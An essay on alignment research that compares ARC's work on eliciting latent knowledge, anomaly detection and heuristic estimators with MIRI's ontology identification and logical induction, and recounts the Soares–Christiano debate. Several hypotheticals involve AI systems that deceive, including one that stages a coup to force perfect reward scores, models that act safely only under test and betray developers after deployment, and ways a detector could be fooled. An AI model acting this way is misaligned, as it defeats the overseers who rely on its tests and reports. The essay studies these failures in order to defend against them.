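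Even training an AI on perfectly accurate scores would not be enough to give it the right goal. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with Cakey, an imaginary AI whose training rewards delicious cakes. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give every cake ten out of ten. Under ARC's plan, people with AI assistance would learn whatever Cakey would have learned about baking, and a solution to ELK would translate this into facts about whether people are alive and well. People would use these facts to score predicted futures, and developers would train a new AI on the scores. ARC believed that solving ELK was much of the difficulty of the plan. But the new AI might still behave well throughout training and catastrophically afterwards, if it had a different goal and scored well only to further that goal.

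Soares's hard part of alignment begins there. ARC hoped that work on ELK would help, because a method that selects an honest reporter over a human simulator with the same loss might also select an honest AI over a deceptive one. The similarity between the two problems is a reason to try this approach, but nobody has shown that the same method would work for both.

How much this matters depends on the AI's design. De Blanc's agent acts on a utility function that a programmer wrote. The vault's AI also has an explicit place for a goal, because a search procedure compares plans by their scores. In systems like these, changing the score directly changes what the AI does. An agent trained end to end may have no such place, in which case developers can influence its goal only through training. ELK is therefore closer to ontology identification as de Blanc posed it in 2011 than to the problem Soares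 described in 2022.

Soares distinguished reading an AI's concepts from directing the AI when he discussed interpretability. He thought interpretability tools would solve the hard problem only if they still worked on difficult concepts in a very capable AI, the AI's architecture happened to make it easy to aim, and people understood the AI deeply enough to aim it. A solution to ELK might let developers read the concepts, but they would still have to find a way to aim the AI at one of them.

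### Would a translated goal supply true answers?

The inference from ontology identification to ELK is more direct. Suppose somebody can find the part of any AI's world model that corresponds to "diamond". They can then look at that part to learn whether the vault still contains a diamond. If they can do the same for "camera", "robber" and the other concepts people use, they have built the direct translator.

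But some solutions to MIRI's problem would not solve ARC's. Arbital's suggestion of restricting an agent to models in a rich causal language works only if the builders can choose the language, but ARC has to accept whatever gradient descent produces. Christiano and colleagues were also less willing than earlier writers to assume that the predictor would contain anything people would normally call a world model. They believed that de Blanc's method of matching two models was vulnerable to counterexamples like those that defeated their own proposals, though de Blanc did not claim it would work in the worst case.

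Soares expected a gap for a different reason. He thought a truthful AI would be much harder to build than a diamond maximiser. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but telling the truth involves how the AI communicates with its operators and what is going on in their minds. Somebody also has to decide which ways of translating the AI's concepts count as manipulation, and what the AI can honestly leave out.

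Soares made this comparison while discussing a separate proposal for truthful AI, and it applies to an AI whose goal is to tell the truth. ARC's reporter only has to calculate an answer, and ARC left out questions whose answers depend on a debatable choice of translation. The gap is therefore smaller for narrow ELK, as long as the reporter is simple enough not to need goals. Soares doubted that such a reporter could keep up with a very capable AI.

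### Wentworth's natural abstractions as a benchmark

Soares's assessment of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions gives a more precise standard for comparing the two problems. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format, and that this format is a fairly objective fact about the world. Someone who mastered it could understand an unfamiliar AI's concepts, and perhaps choose one for the AI to pursue.

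Soares thought this was wrong, at least in its claim that people could come to understand an alien mind's concepts this way. He still credited Wentworth with attacking the real problem. Success would mean taking an AI that had already become far more capable and identifying its concepts in a way that stayed stable as its ontology changed. He called this "step one" in the larger challenge of directing an AI's motivations at the content of a concept it has. (By Soares's account, Wentworth was by then working mostly on a description of human values.)

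Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what in the environment, or in another model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model. ARC considered this essentially equivalent to ontology identification, the problem MIRI was working on. If ARC was right, Soares's preference for Wentworth's work over ELK must come mainly from differences between the proposed solutions. Wentworth relies on a claim about the world that would remain true however much the AI changed. The version of ELK that Soares criticised relies on training a reporter alongside the AI, and he expected the reporter to fall behind it.

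The aim of worst-case ELK comes close to meeting Soares's standard. A method that works however the predictor represents the world must also work after the predictor adopts a new ontology. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought that studying a trained model differed mostly in framing from studying an agent whose ontology changes as it learns. This is reasonable if developers can pause after each change and train a new reporter before the AI acts. If the AI's concepts change while it is working, developers need a translation that changes at the same time, which a method for frozen models does not provide.

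A single direct translator does not meet the standard, because it depends on how its particular predictor arranges its variables. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would give gibberish answers if somebody rearranged them. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues at ARC considered exploiting this difference by penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. The breaker responds with a human simulator that has memorised what its own predictor looks like and gives nonsense answers when paired with any other. Memorising the predictor takes little space if the predictor has a short description, as a model of countless atoms obeying the same few laws might.

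So the reporter that survives a change of ontology without retraining is the one developers are trying to avoid. Any stability has to come from the procedure that finds the translation. Soares credited Wentworth for aiming at such a procedure but didn't believe he would get one. ARC's aim deserves similar credit, but its 2021 proposals do not, since they all depend on which reporter gradient descent happens to produce.

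### Diamond as the cause of a regularity

ARC's later work suggests a way to find the translation without relying on that preference. In an early version, from the 2021 report, people could describe diamond as some unknown configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and appears in the earth's mantle. A search would then look for a part of the predictor that fits this description. A few facts might be enough to identify diamond, and people could check the result against the other things they know about it. The difficulty was defining the search so that it excluded the human simulator.

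This approach can work even if people are wrong about the cause. Christiano and colleagues imagined people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people use that word to explain. If a bioterrorist has poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the pattern looks the same.

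In its 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center applied this idea to the vault. If the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after a robber acts, it seems plausible to define the robber's action as "not stealing the diamond", without having to find a variable that means "diamond".

In one of the post's toy problems, a program draws a picture from a string of 10,000 bits. The bits specify lines, circles, squares and other shapes, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually it fires because the program has drawn a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The task is to distinguish these cases by examining how the program and the detector work internally.

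ARC's approach is close to Arbital's suggestion of looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Arbital's version needs a model in which diamond is a natural category, whereas ARC's needs only an explanation of the forecasts, which could involve the whole network. But ARC has not managed to define the notion of explanation it relies on. A picture of a diamond also has a long chain of causes, and ARC's approach doesn't specify which one people mean. ARC concluded that a single sensor could never be enough to identify it, so it proposed comparing several.

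### An alien concept, or a deceptive one

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar objected that an explanation of the forecasts might not be about diamonds. People's explanation, φ, is that there is a diamond, the cameras work, and the predictor understands this. Another explanation, π, is in terms of the predictor's circuits. Both account for the forecasts in training. But π might involve an alien concept that resembles "diamond" only in training, or circuits that only appear to represent the persistence of objects. On a new input, π could then still explain the forecast even though φ was false. Vikrant Varma added the example of a robber who exploits this difference by doing something that satisfies the AI's alien notion of persistence but not ours.

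Christiano was willing to assume that the AI's concepts were as strange as possible, but he did not think one circuit could naturally produce both its normal forecasts and the forecast that the diamond would look undisturbed. Something must make the diamond look undisturbed, and he wanted to know what it was and what such a circuit would be. ARC's detector flags a forecast if even one adequate explanation of the training cases fails to account for it, so an explanation that also covered the new forecast would do no harm as long as another covered only the training cases. If the predictor was just wrong about what the camera would show, developers could train it on the new data.

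Varma's other example was a model that reasons about deception during training, perhaps because it has read ARC's post. This reasoning helps cause the model's honest answers, so it is part of π from the beginning. Christiano replied that if the model always considers whether to betray its developers and in training always decides to tell the truth, one can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth". The modified explanation still accounts for everything in training but not for the model's first lie, so the detector flags the lie.

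This is a good answer if the model makes a separate decision about honesty. It is less clear what to replace in a model that calculates each answer directly from its goals and never represents honesty as an option.

Both of Christiano's replies assume that if two mechanisms can produce the same result, there is some way to distinguish them. He gave an example from number theory. If n is prime, then for every whole number x,

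xⁿ ≡ x (mod n)

If n is prime, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass this test. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers. Someone who defined a prime as "whatever usually makes a number pass" would need a way to exclude those seven, and a simple change to the test does this. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient algorithm could tell apart. But he could not explain why there should always be such an algorithm, and he asked for counterexamples.

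Kumar also argued that ARC's approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is not safe but still predicts, for the usual reason, that it will look safe. Kumar said the usual reason cannot apply if the predictor knows the diamond is not safe, so ARC seemed to have solved ELK by redefining knowledge.

Christiano disagreed. People could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. Or, to avoid the word "know", they could look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with its sensors without any heuristic argument revealing it. If ARC learned to find explanations, it could test them on real cases of tampering. He accepted that the approach depended on a philosophical claim and several unsolved technical problems.

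By this point ARC was working on questions closer to MIRI's. In the same discussion, Christiano said that ARC had begun with simple options that avoided philosophical problems and had since given up on "the easy outs". It was now trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. In 2021, ARC had expected this approach to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had studied for years. It hoped to find a new way to approach them because it needed the answer for a specific purpose, distinguishing one reporter from another.

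A definition based on the usual cause still has trouble when a familiar outcome comes about in a new way. A commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of an AI that invents a cure for cancer, where the patient cannot recover for the normal reason because nobody has recovered that way before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, even though the cure keeps them healthy in a new way. He was less confident in ARC's method for separating the two than in the general direction of the research.

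Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar case, in which an AI makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. They required the AI only to report that the strawberry had an unusual origin, not to decide whether it was really a strawberry. A person who wanted an ordinary strawberry could ask which plant it came from, then where that plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

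Questions like these could protect a diamond that is already in a vault. But a diamond maximiser would make nearly all its diamond by new methods, so it needs to recognise diamond even when its origin is unusual. ARC's definition could make this possible only if comparing several sensors identifies the diamond, and ARC had mostly set that question aside until it knew more about explanations. In 2026 Christiano still considered his account of how to point to a diamond far from complete.

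## Are heuristic estimators a new attack on logical uncertainty?

The definition of π fixes all its digits, but hardly anyone could say whether the 87,653rd is even or odd. *Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper from MIRI, uses this digit to distinguish two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still not know its input, which might depend on an unseen coin toss whose result can't be found by reasoning. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit is even, that person could find the answer by calculating for long enough. This is called logical uncertainty, because the answer already follows from what the person knows.

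Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In formal logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

ARC's questions about neural networks are also cases of logical uncertainty. A network's parameters and an exact description of its inputs determine its average output, so a developer who has both is unsure of the average only because they haven't computed it. It is less clear whether a heuristic estimator could do what MIRI wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty.

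### Christiano's papers of 2013 and 2014

The paper that Christiano wrote with Yudkowsky and others in 2013 concerned beliefs about one's own beliefs. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and MIRI described the new result as a "loophole" in his theorem. The paper replaces truth with a probability P and asks only for approximate self-knowledge:

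if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) is less than 1/2. If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be exactly 1/2. The system can be certain that P(G) is within any given distance of 1/2, but not that it is exactly 1/2. Christiano's idea was to use a fixed-point theorem to show that such a consistent set of probabilities exists. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the result does not provide a way to compute them.

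Christiano's 2014 paper was about reasoners that have to compute their beliefs. Such a reasoner can't work out everything its beliefs imply, so it can't keep them fully consistent. According to the abstract MIRI published, the main difficulty was relaxing the demand for consistency without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn correctly from evidence.

*Logical Induction* later grouped this paper with other methods that let a reasoner ignore an implication until somebody has proved it. MIRI criticized these methods for leaving open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Heuristic estimators are meant for this situation, in which people have arguments but no proof. In that respect, Christiano's later work responds to a gap that MIRI saw in his earlier work.

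MIRI had divided the problem in two. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes one part as "recognizing patterns about logical relationships between claims". For example, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The other part is using frequencies. If 90% of similar claims have turned out to be true, a reasoner that can't check the next one should give it a probability of about 90%. The reasoner also needs a way to decide which claims are similar. Logical induction handles both parts with a single rule.

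### A market in mathematical sentences

In logical induction, probabilities are prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day a deductive process adds to a list of theorems. *Logical Induction* compares this process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and traders buy and sell at them. A trader can be any rule that turns the price history into orders, as long as its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

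The logical induction criterion is that no such trader can exploit the market. Exploiting the market means, very roughly, earning unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017).

Suppose the mathematicians have proved that P and Q cannot both be true, but a share in each costs 60 cents. A trader who sells one of each receives $1.20 and will owe at most $1, a risk-free gain of at least 20 cents. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the market can count this gain before anyone knows whether P or Q is true. The paper considers every "world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far. P and Q are not both true in any of these worlds. The same method lets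 the market put sensible prices on sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

The market learns frequencies in a similar way. Suppose it charges 15 cents for every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader who sells one share in each will pay out $1 about one time in ten, and so gains 5 cents per share on average. The market stops losing money only when the price falls towards 10 cents. This works without an explanation of why the digits of π look random, as long as the mathematicians keep calculating them and no efficient trader can predict them any better.

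Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader makes no trades. The program combines a growing number of traders into one and finds prices for the combination. This works only if a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders would buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. This sentence is the market version of the sentence G from the 2013 paper.

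Many other properties follow from the criterion. The prices become logically consistent in the limit, and they reflect patterns among mathematical truths, often long before the mathematicians reach the relevant proofs. They do not stay at 0 or 1 for sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and claimed that their algorithm has 12 of them.

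They still called it "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of days. The criterion therefore does not restrict the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

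### Theorems and arguments

ARC's complaint was that logical induction didn't supply what it wanted, which was a written set of rules for what makes a heuristic argument good. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that a logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) would not automatically raise its probability that there are infinitely many twin primes when shown the heuristic argument for it. It would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing them make good predictions. Christiano and colleagues thought mathematicians were in much the same position, having learned from experience that these arguments usually work. A neural network trained to predict mathematical truths might also become a good heuristic estimator, but ARC wanted to understand what such a network would have learned.

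A logical inductor receives a stream of theorems, while a heuristic estimator receives a quantity and arguments about it. The estimator does not look for the arguments itself. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes the goal as a unified framework for making estimates from a very large class of arguments, rather than separate methods for particular problems.

An example from the 2022 paper shows what it means to combine arguments. The task is to estimate the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point in a network once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. Suppose the average link weight gives a rough estimate of 100. An argument about the links that leave each point changes this to 150, and a separate argument about the links that arrive at each point changes it to 80. If the two corrections are independent,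 the combined estimate is

100 × 150/100 × 80/100 = 120

whichever argument comes first. A logical inductor has no rule of this kind. It would have to learn from earlier cases how far to trust each argument.

The outputs are more alike. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, while a heuristic estimator estimates one quantity at a time. But the probability of a sentence is the estimate for a quantity that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

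Logical inductors and heuristic estimators differ more over what counts as an error. For a logical inductor, an error is a pattern of prices that an efficient trader could exploit without limit, while for a heuristic estimator it is a sign that somebody has overlooked an argument. On some networks, for example, the combined estimate for round trips was much worse than the rough one. Christiano and colleagues found that they had imagined drawing links at random but had ignored the chance of drawing the same link twice. A repeated link ruins both corrections at once, so the corrections are not independent. Accounting for this gave better estimates.

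The two methods also treat certainty differently. An ARC estimator may give the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1 without a proof, then change its answer completely when someone finds a counterargument. A logical inductor never settles on 1 for a sentence without a proof. Most algorithms for logical uncertainty work the same way, and Christiano and colleagues count his 2014 algorithm among them. They ask whether withholding certainty without a proof is a fundamental principle of reasoning, or whether every true statement is true for a reason that an argument could supply.

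They proposed a test based on the second possibility. If a statement is true, arguments against it should never permanently reduce its probability to 0, because there should always be a further argument that raises it again. An estimator could pass by never giving an unrefuted statement a probability of 0, or by always accepting the longest argument. Passing therefore means little unless the estimator also has the other properties that ARC wants.

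ARC sets a much stricter limit on compute than MIRI did. Under the matching sampling principle, a heuristic estimator may use no more compute than random sampling of the same accuracy. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that uses less for wide networks with random parameters. But ARC's limit excludes the compute used to find the arguments, whereas a logical inductor's running time includes the traders' work of finding patterns.

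### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues looked for a further condition that a good estimator should meet. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, the natural guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 changes this to

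5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs it is 78, the correct answer.

Before seeing the first proof, the estimator has no reason to expect a change in either direction. If somebody asks what its estimate will be after that proof, it should answer 90. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and require that for every smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

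G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A second property, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should not be able to predict its error from its estimate of another quantity. If it could, it could improve its answer by adding a multiple of that estimate.

Logical inductors have a similar property, but only in the limit. The gap between a sentence's current probability and the inductor's expectation of its probability on a chosen later day shrinks towards zero as the days pass, though it may be large today. ARC's condition has to hold exactly, whenever one set of arguments contains the other. Garrabrant and colleagues could derive the limiting property from their criterion, and had an algorithm that met it. Christiano and colleagues at ARC had no satisfactory estimator, and hoped that the right conditions would help them find one.

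Iterated estimation and error orthogonality did not help much. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by checking whether a question was about its own future estimate and, if so, returning its current one. This would not make it any better at estimating other quantities. Both properties describe what the estimator does when given its own code, so they are also little help in deciding how it should estimate a simple sum.

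Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more objective version, which uses the actual average error over a known collection of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0

Suppose each problem is to compute 2a + 3b, where a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3b has an average error of 0, but its error is always 2a, so anyone who knows a can predict it. With X = a, the left-hand side is E[2a × a] = 2, so the estimator fails the test.

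Even this condition was too demanding in two harder cases. For the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables, Christiano and colleagues proved that finding an accurate estimator of a simple, linear kind is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. For the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries, they found an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gave a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. They concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed and left the right form of the condition as an open question.

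Research on logical uncertainty was in a similar state before 2016. Researchers had a long list of properties that a good reasoner should have, some of them incompatible, but no single principle behind them. Garrabrant and colleagues found one by requiring that the reasoner not lose to any efficient trader. ARC's matching sampling principle similarly requires that a mechanistic estimator not lose to random sampling. But ARC still can't formally define a mechanistic estimator, so its principle doesn't yet serve the same purpose.

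### From seen cases to unseen ones

A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, which Christiano and colleagues call inductive reasoning. ARC's estimator differs mainly in that it is meant to be deductive.

In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed a pattern that shows what ARC gives up. Prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave a remainder of 1. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. For nearly every N, most of the odd primes below N leave a remainder of 3. If a market priced each claim of this kind at 50 cents, a trader could make money by always betting on 3, so a logical inductor would learn the pattern.

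A deductive estimator would need an argument to predict this, and one exists. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If primes and their powers together are split evenly between remainders 1 and 3, the primes alone must favour 3 to offset the squares. Christiano and colleagues believed that mathematicians took many decades to recognise this. Until then, a logical inductor would have given a better answer than a deductive estimator.

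They accepted that observed evidence should sometimes override a heuristic argument. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, it would be foolish to keep betting that they would appear at the expected rate. They thought realistic reasoning needed both induction and deduction, but they concentrated on deduction because people had done less to formalise it and because it seemed more likely to follow simple general rules.

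Winer's example for the Alignment Research Center, the average of the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2³⁰, lets us measure the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. If 1,000 of the function's values, each +1 or −1, sum to +60, sampling estimates the average as 60/1,000, while a mechanistic estimator gives 60/2³⁰. The table also shows a hypothetical case with a million evaluations.

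| Numbers evaluated | Sum | Sampling estimate | Mechanistic estimate | Chance of a sum this far from 0 if each value were a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +60 | 0.06 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 6% |
| 1,000,000 | +60,000 | 0.06 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | practically none |

With 1,000 evaluations, the mechanistic estimate is much better. A sum of +60 could easily be luck, and sampling typically has an error of about 0.03 (1/√1,000). If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 (1/√2³⁰) of 0.

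With a million evaluations, the coin-flip assumption is no longer believable and sampling is clearly right. ARC would conclude that the bias must have a reason. But the mechanistic estimator's answer will stay close to 0 until somebody finds that reason and gives it to the estimator.

ARC accepts this drawback because a model might behave well only under test. The Liouville function has the same values whether or not anyone checks them, but a deceptive model could recognise a test and give safe answers until it was deployed. A million safe answers would then be very weak evidence about the next one, however carefully the developers had chosen their test questions.

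A logical inductor could make the same mistake. Suppose it prices the sentence "the model's next output is safe". Traders that buy shares in it make money throughout testing, and the price approaches $1. The price falls only after the model has started to misbehave. The criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes, but a single one could be a disaster for the developers. A trader that studied the model's code might predict the misbehavior, but a logical inductor weights traders by their records, and this trader would have no record of making such predictions correctly.

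Winer applies the same distrust to the inside of the model. He describes mechanistic estimation as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but checking neurons one by one wouldn't show that the network is safe, because deception lies in how they interact. The pieces therefore have to be independent of each other as well as simple. Many of ARC's methods build an estimate from terms that are uncorrelated as far as anybody can tell. The traders in a logical inductor don't have to be independent or simple, and can be arbitrarily complicated as long as they are efficient.

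This rule only ensures that good behaviour on the tested inputs does not count as evidence about the others. It does not detect deception on its own. If nobody has found the part of the network that recognises tests, a mechanistic estimator may also put the chance of catastrophe close to 0, as in the second row of the table, where its estimate stayed near 0.

### A theory of the reasoner or a tool for inspecting it

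MIRI and ARC wanted their theories for different purposes. *Logical Induction* presents a theory of the reasoner, and its criterion is intended to capture part of what it means to reason well about logical facts with limited resources. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI researcher explained that the AI systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

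In 2022 Christiano and colleagues at ARC wrote that they were mainly interested in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks. They did not expect these arguments to describe how the networks themselves reason.

These purposes explain most of the disagreement about induction. A theory of good reasoning must allow learning from experience, because good reasoners do it all the time, but someone inspecting a system that may be trying to pass the inspection has a reason to forbid it. Both positions can be right, so ARC's rule is not an objection to logical induction as an account of rational belief.

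Heuristic estimators are therefore a new approach to one part of logical uncertainty, the question of how an argument that falls short of proof should change an estimate. A logical inductor learns this from experience. A reasoner with both methods could use an estimator to judge a new argument about primes, and could notice from past cases, as Chebyshev did, when an argument was missing.

Even a perfect heuristic estimator would not give MIRI everything it wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein hoped such a theory would help work out what would happen if a deterministic agent took an action it will not in fact take. Garrabrant and colleagues considered it unclear how well logical induction handles such questions, and none of ARC's conditions for an estimator addresses them. ARC does not need to answer them as long as it only wants to know how a given network behaves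 on a given set of inputs.

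## Would elicitation survive a jump in capabilities? Soares and Christiano

ARC's methods apply to a particular network that developers can stop and examine. In July 2022 Soares objected that a dangerous AI might change too quickly for this. He expected its abilities to grow so fast and in such unfamiliar ways that a reporter would stop working when people most needed it. His post criticises many research plans for missing what he considers the hard part of alignment. Its few hundred words on ELK are MIRI's fullest published verdict on it. Christiano answered in a much longer comment.

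### The plan Soares had in mind

Soares wrote his criticism as a dialogue with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, rather than with Christiano, who had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. The imaginary Greenblatt wants to train the AI together with two other systems. The first, the "ELK head", is a reporter that reveals what the AI knows, including when it starts to consider deceiving people. The second is an adversary that uses the reporter's answers to draw out bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent can correct it. The imaginary Greenblatt doesn't think this is asking for much, because if gradient descent can find an intelligent reasoner, a matching procedure should be able to find its decoder.

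Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans and making them stupider than they were. Several of the people he discussed replied that he had got them wrong. Soares had said, for instance, that Wentworth's main focus was a description of human values, but Wentworth said he had never spent much time on one. Another commenter said they would be embarrassed to criticise imaginary paraphrases of researchers instead of quoting their published work.

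The paraphrase of ELK differs from ARC's account in two ways. ARC never assumed that a decoder would be easy to find, and most of its 2021 report describes cases in which training finds the wrong one. ARC also didn't plan to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because, as an ARC researcher told Soares, the AI "might just not know". Neither difference weakens his argument much, because Soares set aside whether anyone could build the reporter and asked what would happen to it if the AI suddenly became far more capable.

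### Abilities that training did not supply

Soares imagines that all three systems are running when the AI takes its sharp left turn. The AI is now dangerous, and conflicts between its goals and its developers' goals, which it had never noticed, begin to matter. The developers have to remove these conflicts, and Soares's first objection is that gradient descent may not be able to do this. If the AI's recent gains came from something other than gradient descent, as many human abilities come from culture rather than genes, training the AI on examples of its behaviour may correct that behaviour only slowly or not at all.

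Christiano replied that he often thought about abilities that come from elsewhere, and he gave four examples. Some seemed to him to be real problems, but he didn't think any was fatal to ARC's approach.

The AI might search for good ideas internally. Suppose the vault's predictor has no model of a new kind of thief. Whenever it receives unfamiliar footage, it could try thousands of models and use the one that fits best. Gradient descent would have produced the search, but the model that the search found would never have appeared during training.

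Christiano thought that aligning such a search was very similar to aligning gradient descent, which is itself a search. The difference is that developers can't intervene in the internal search directly, so they need gradient descent to produce a network that aligns its own search. Training therefore has to reward such networks, and they have to be nearly as easy to find as networks whose search is unaligned. ARC tentatively thought that its approaches to ontology identification would meet the first condition if they worked at all. Christiano found the second hard to discuss until the rest of the method was clearer, though he saw no reason in principle it should be hard to meet. He was not especially worried that the internal search might use an unfamiliar algorithm, because gradient descent seemed to him among the hardest searches to align and ARC tried not to rely on its peculiarities.

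Something like natural selection might also happen inside the network. Patterns of thought that are good at gaining influence could come to dominate the AI's behaviour, even if the AI never predicted they would be useful. Christiano compared this to ideas that spread so well among people that they overpower human planning. In an extreme case, a large enough network could be catastrophically misaligned before any training, just because patterns of activity compete with one another during a single run. Developers have less control over this selection than over a search. They might be able to run deliberate searches that are more powerful than the accidental selection, provided the searches also captured whatever was useful about it. Christiano thought this would be tough but not obviously impossible. ARC gave the problem low priority because it was so remote from existing systems.

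Christiano's remaining examples were an AI that reasons about how to think better and an AI that adopts new algorithms. In both cases, he argued that if the developers have succeeded so far, the AI itself will try to improve its thinking in ways that keep it aligned. He used the comparison with evolution to make the opposite point from Soares, saying that if people had cared about how much human DNA there was in the universe, they would have tried to build a culture that helped produce more of it.

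A well-meaning AI could still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build an AI that wants paperclips. Christiano accepted that this was a real problem, but the AI would see it as a problem too. He thought people should treat it much as they treat the alignment difficulties future humans may face, by trying to leave their successors in a good position to deal with it. AI would make new problems arrive faster, but it would also speed up work on solutions.

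Christiano's reply is strongest on internal search, because there he can say what developers would have to achieve. On self-improvement, it assumes that the AI is already aligned when the improvement begins, which Soares doubts. Soares expects flaws that made no difference earlier to become important once the AI is capable enough to act on them. Humans never cared about their DNA, so the two analogies describe different starting points, and neither helps determine which one training would produce.

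Rohin Shah thought a jump in capabilities was unlikely, and said this was the main reason the plans he considered did not address it. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. He had published a list of research directions that he did not expect to work if the problem turned out to be hard.

### Concepts the reporter has never met

Soares's second objection is that the AI's concepts may quickly become unintelligible to the reporter. He imagines somebody scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout their evolution. By the time they are primates, the observer can decode the visual cortex and tell fairly well what they are picturing. Then our ancestors invent language and many abstract ideas, and the same tools do little to help interpret thoughts about topology. He expected a reporter's abilities to "fall off a cliff" in the same way.

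Christiano answered that ARC did not intend to train a reporter once and then leave it alone. The reporter would change along with the model. ARC usually considered a single step of gradient descent, and asked how to find a good reporter after the step if there was a good one before it. If Mₜ is the model after t steps and Rₜ is its reporter, ARC needs a procedure for which

Rₜ is good for Mₜ ⇒ Rₜ₊₁ is good for Mₜ₊₁

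If the first reporter is good and this holds at every step, the last reporter is good too, however alien the final model's concepts are. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, so nobody has to interpret the final model from scratch.

The procedure would have to be very reliable. If one step in 100,000 spoiled the reporter, a training run of a million steps would spoil it about ten times, and later steps would have to repair the damage. The argument also doesn't cover what happens between steps. One commenter described training in which the AI thinks, learns and plans for a billion subjective seconds (about 32 years) before gradient descent adjusts it again. The AI's concepts could change completely in that time while developers were still using the old reporter.

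Christiano recognised this possibility. He thought Soares was either saying only that ELK might be impossible or repeating his first objection, in which case developers need a reporter that can also follow whatever the model learns by means other than gradient descent. This seems right. If all of the AI's new concepts came from gradient descent, Soares would need another reason to think that a reporter trained alongside the AI could not keep up. The story about brain scans does not provide one, because the observer in it has to improve the scanning tools by hand.

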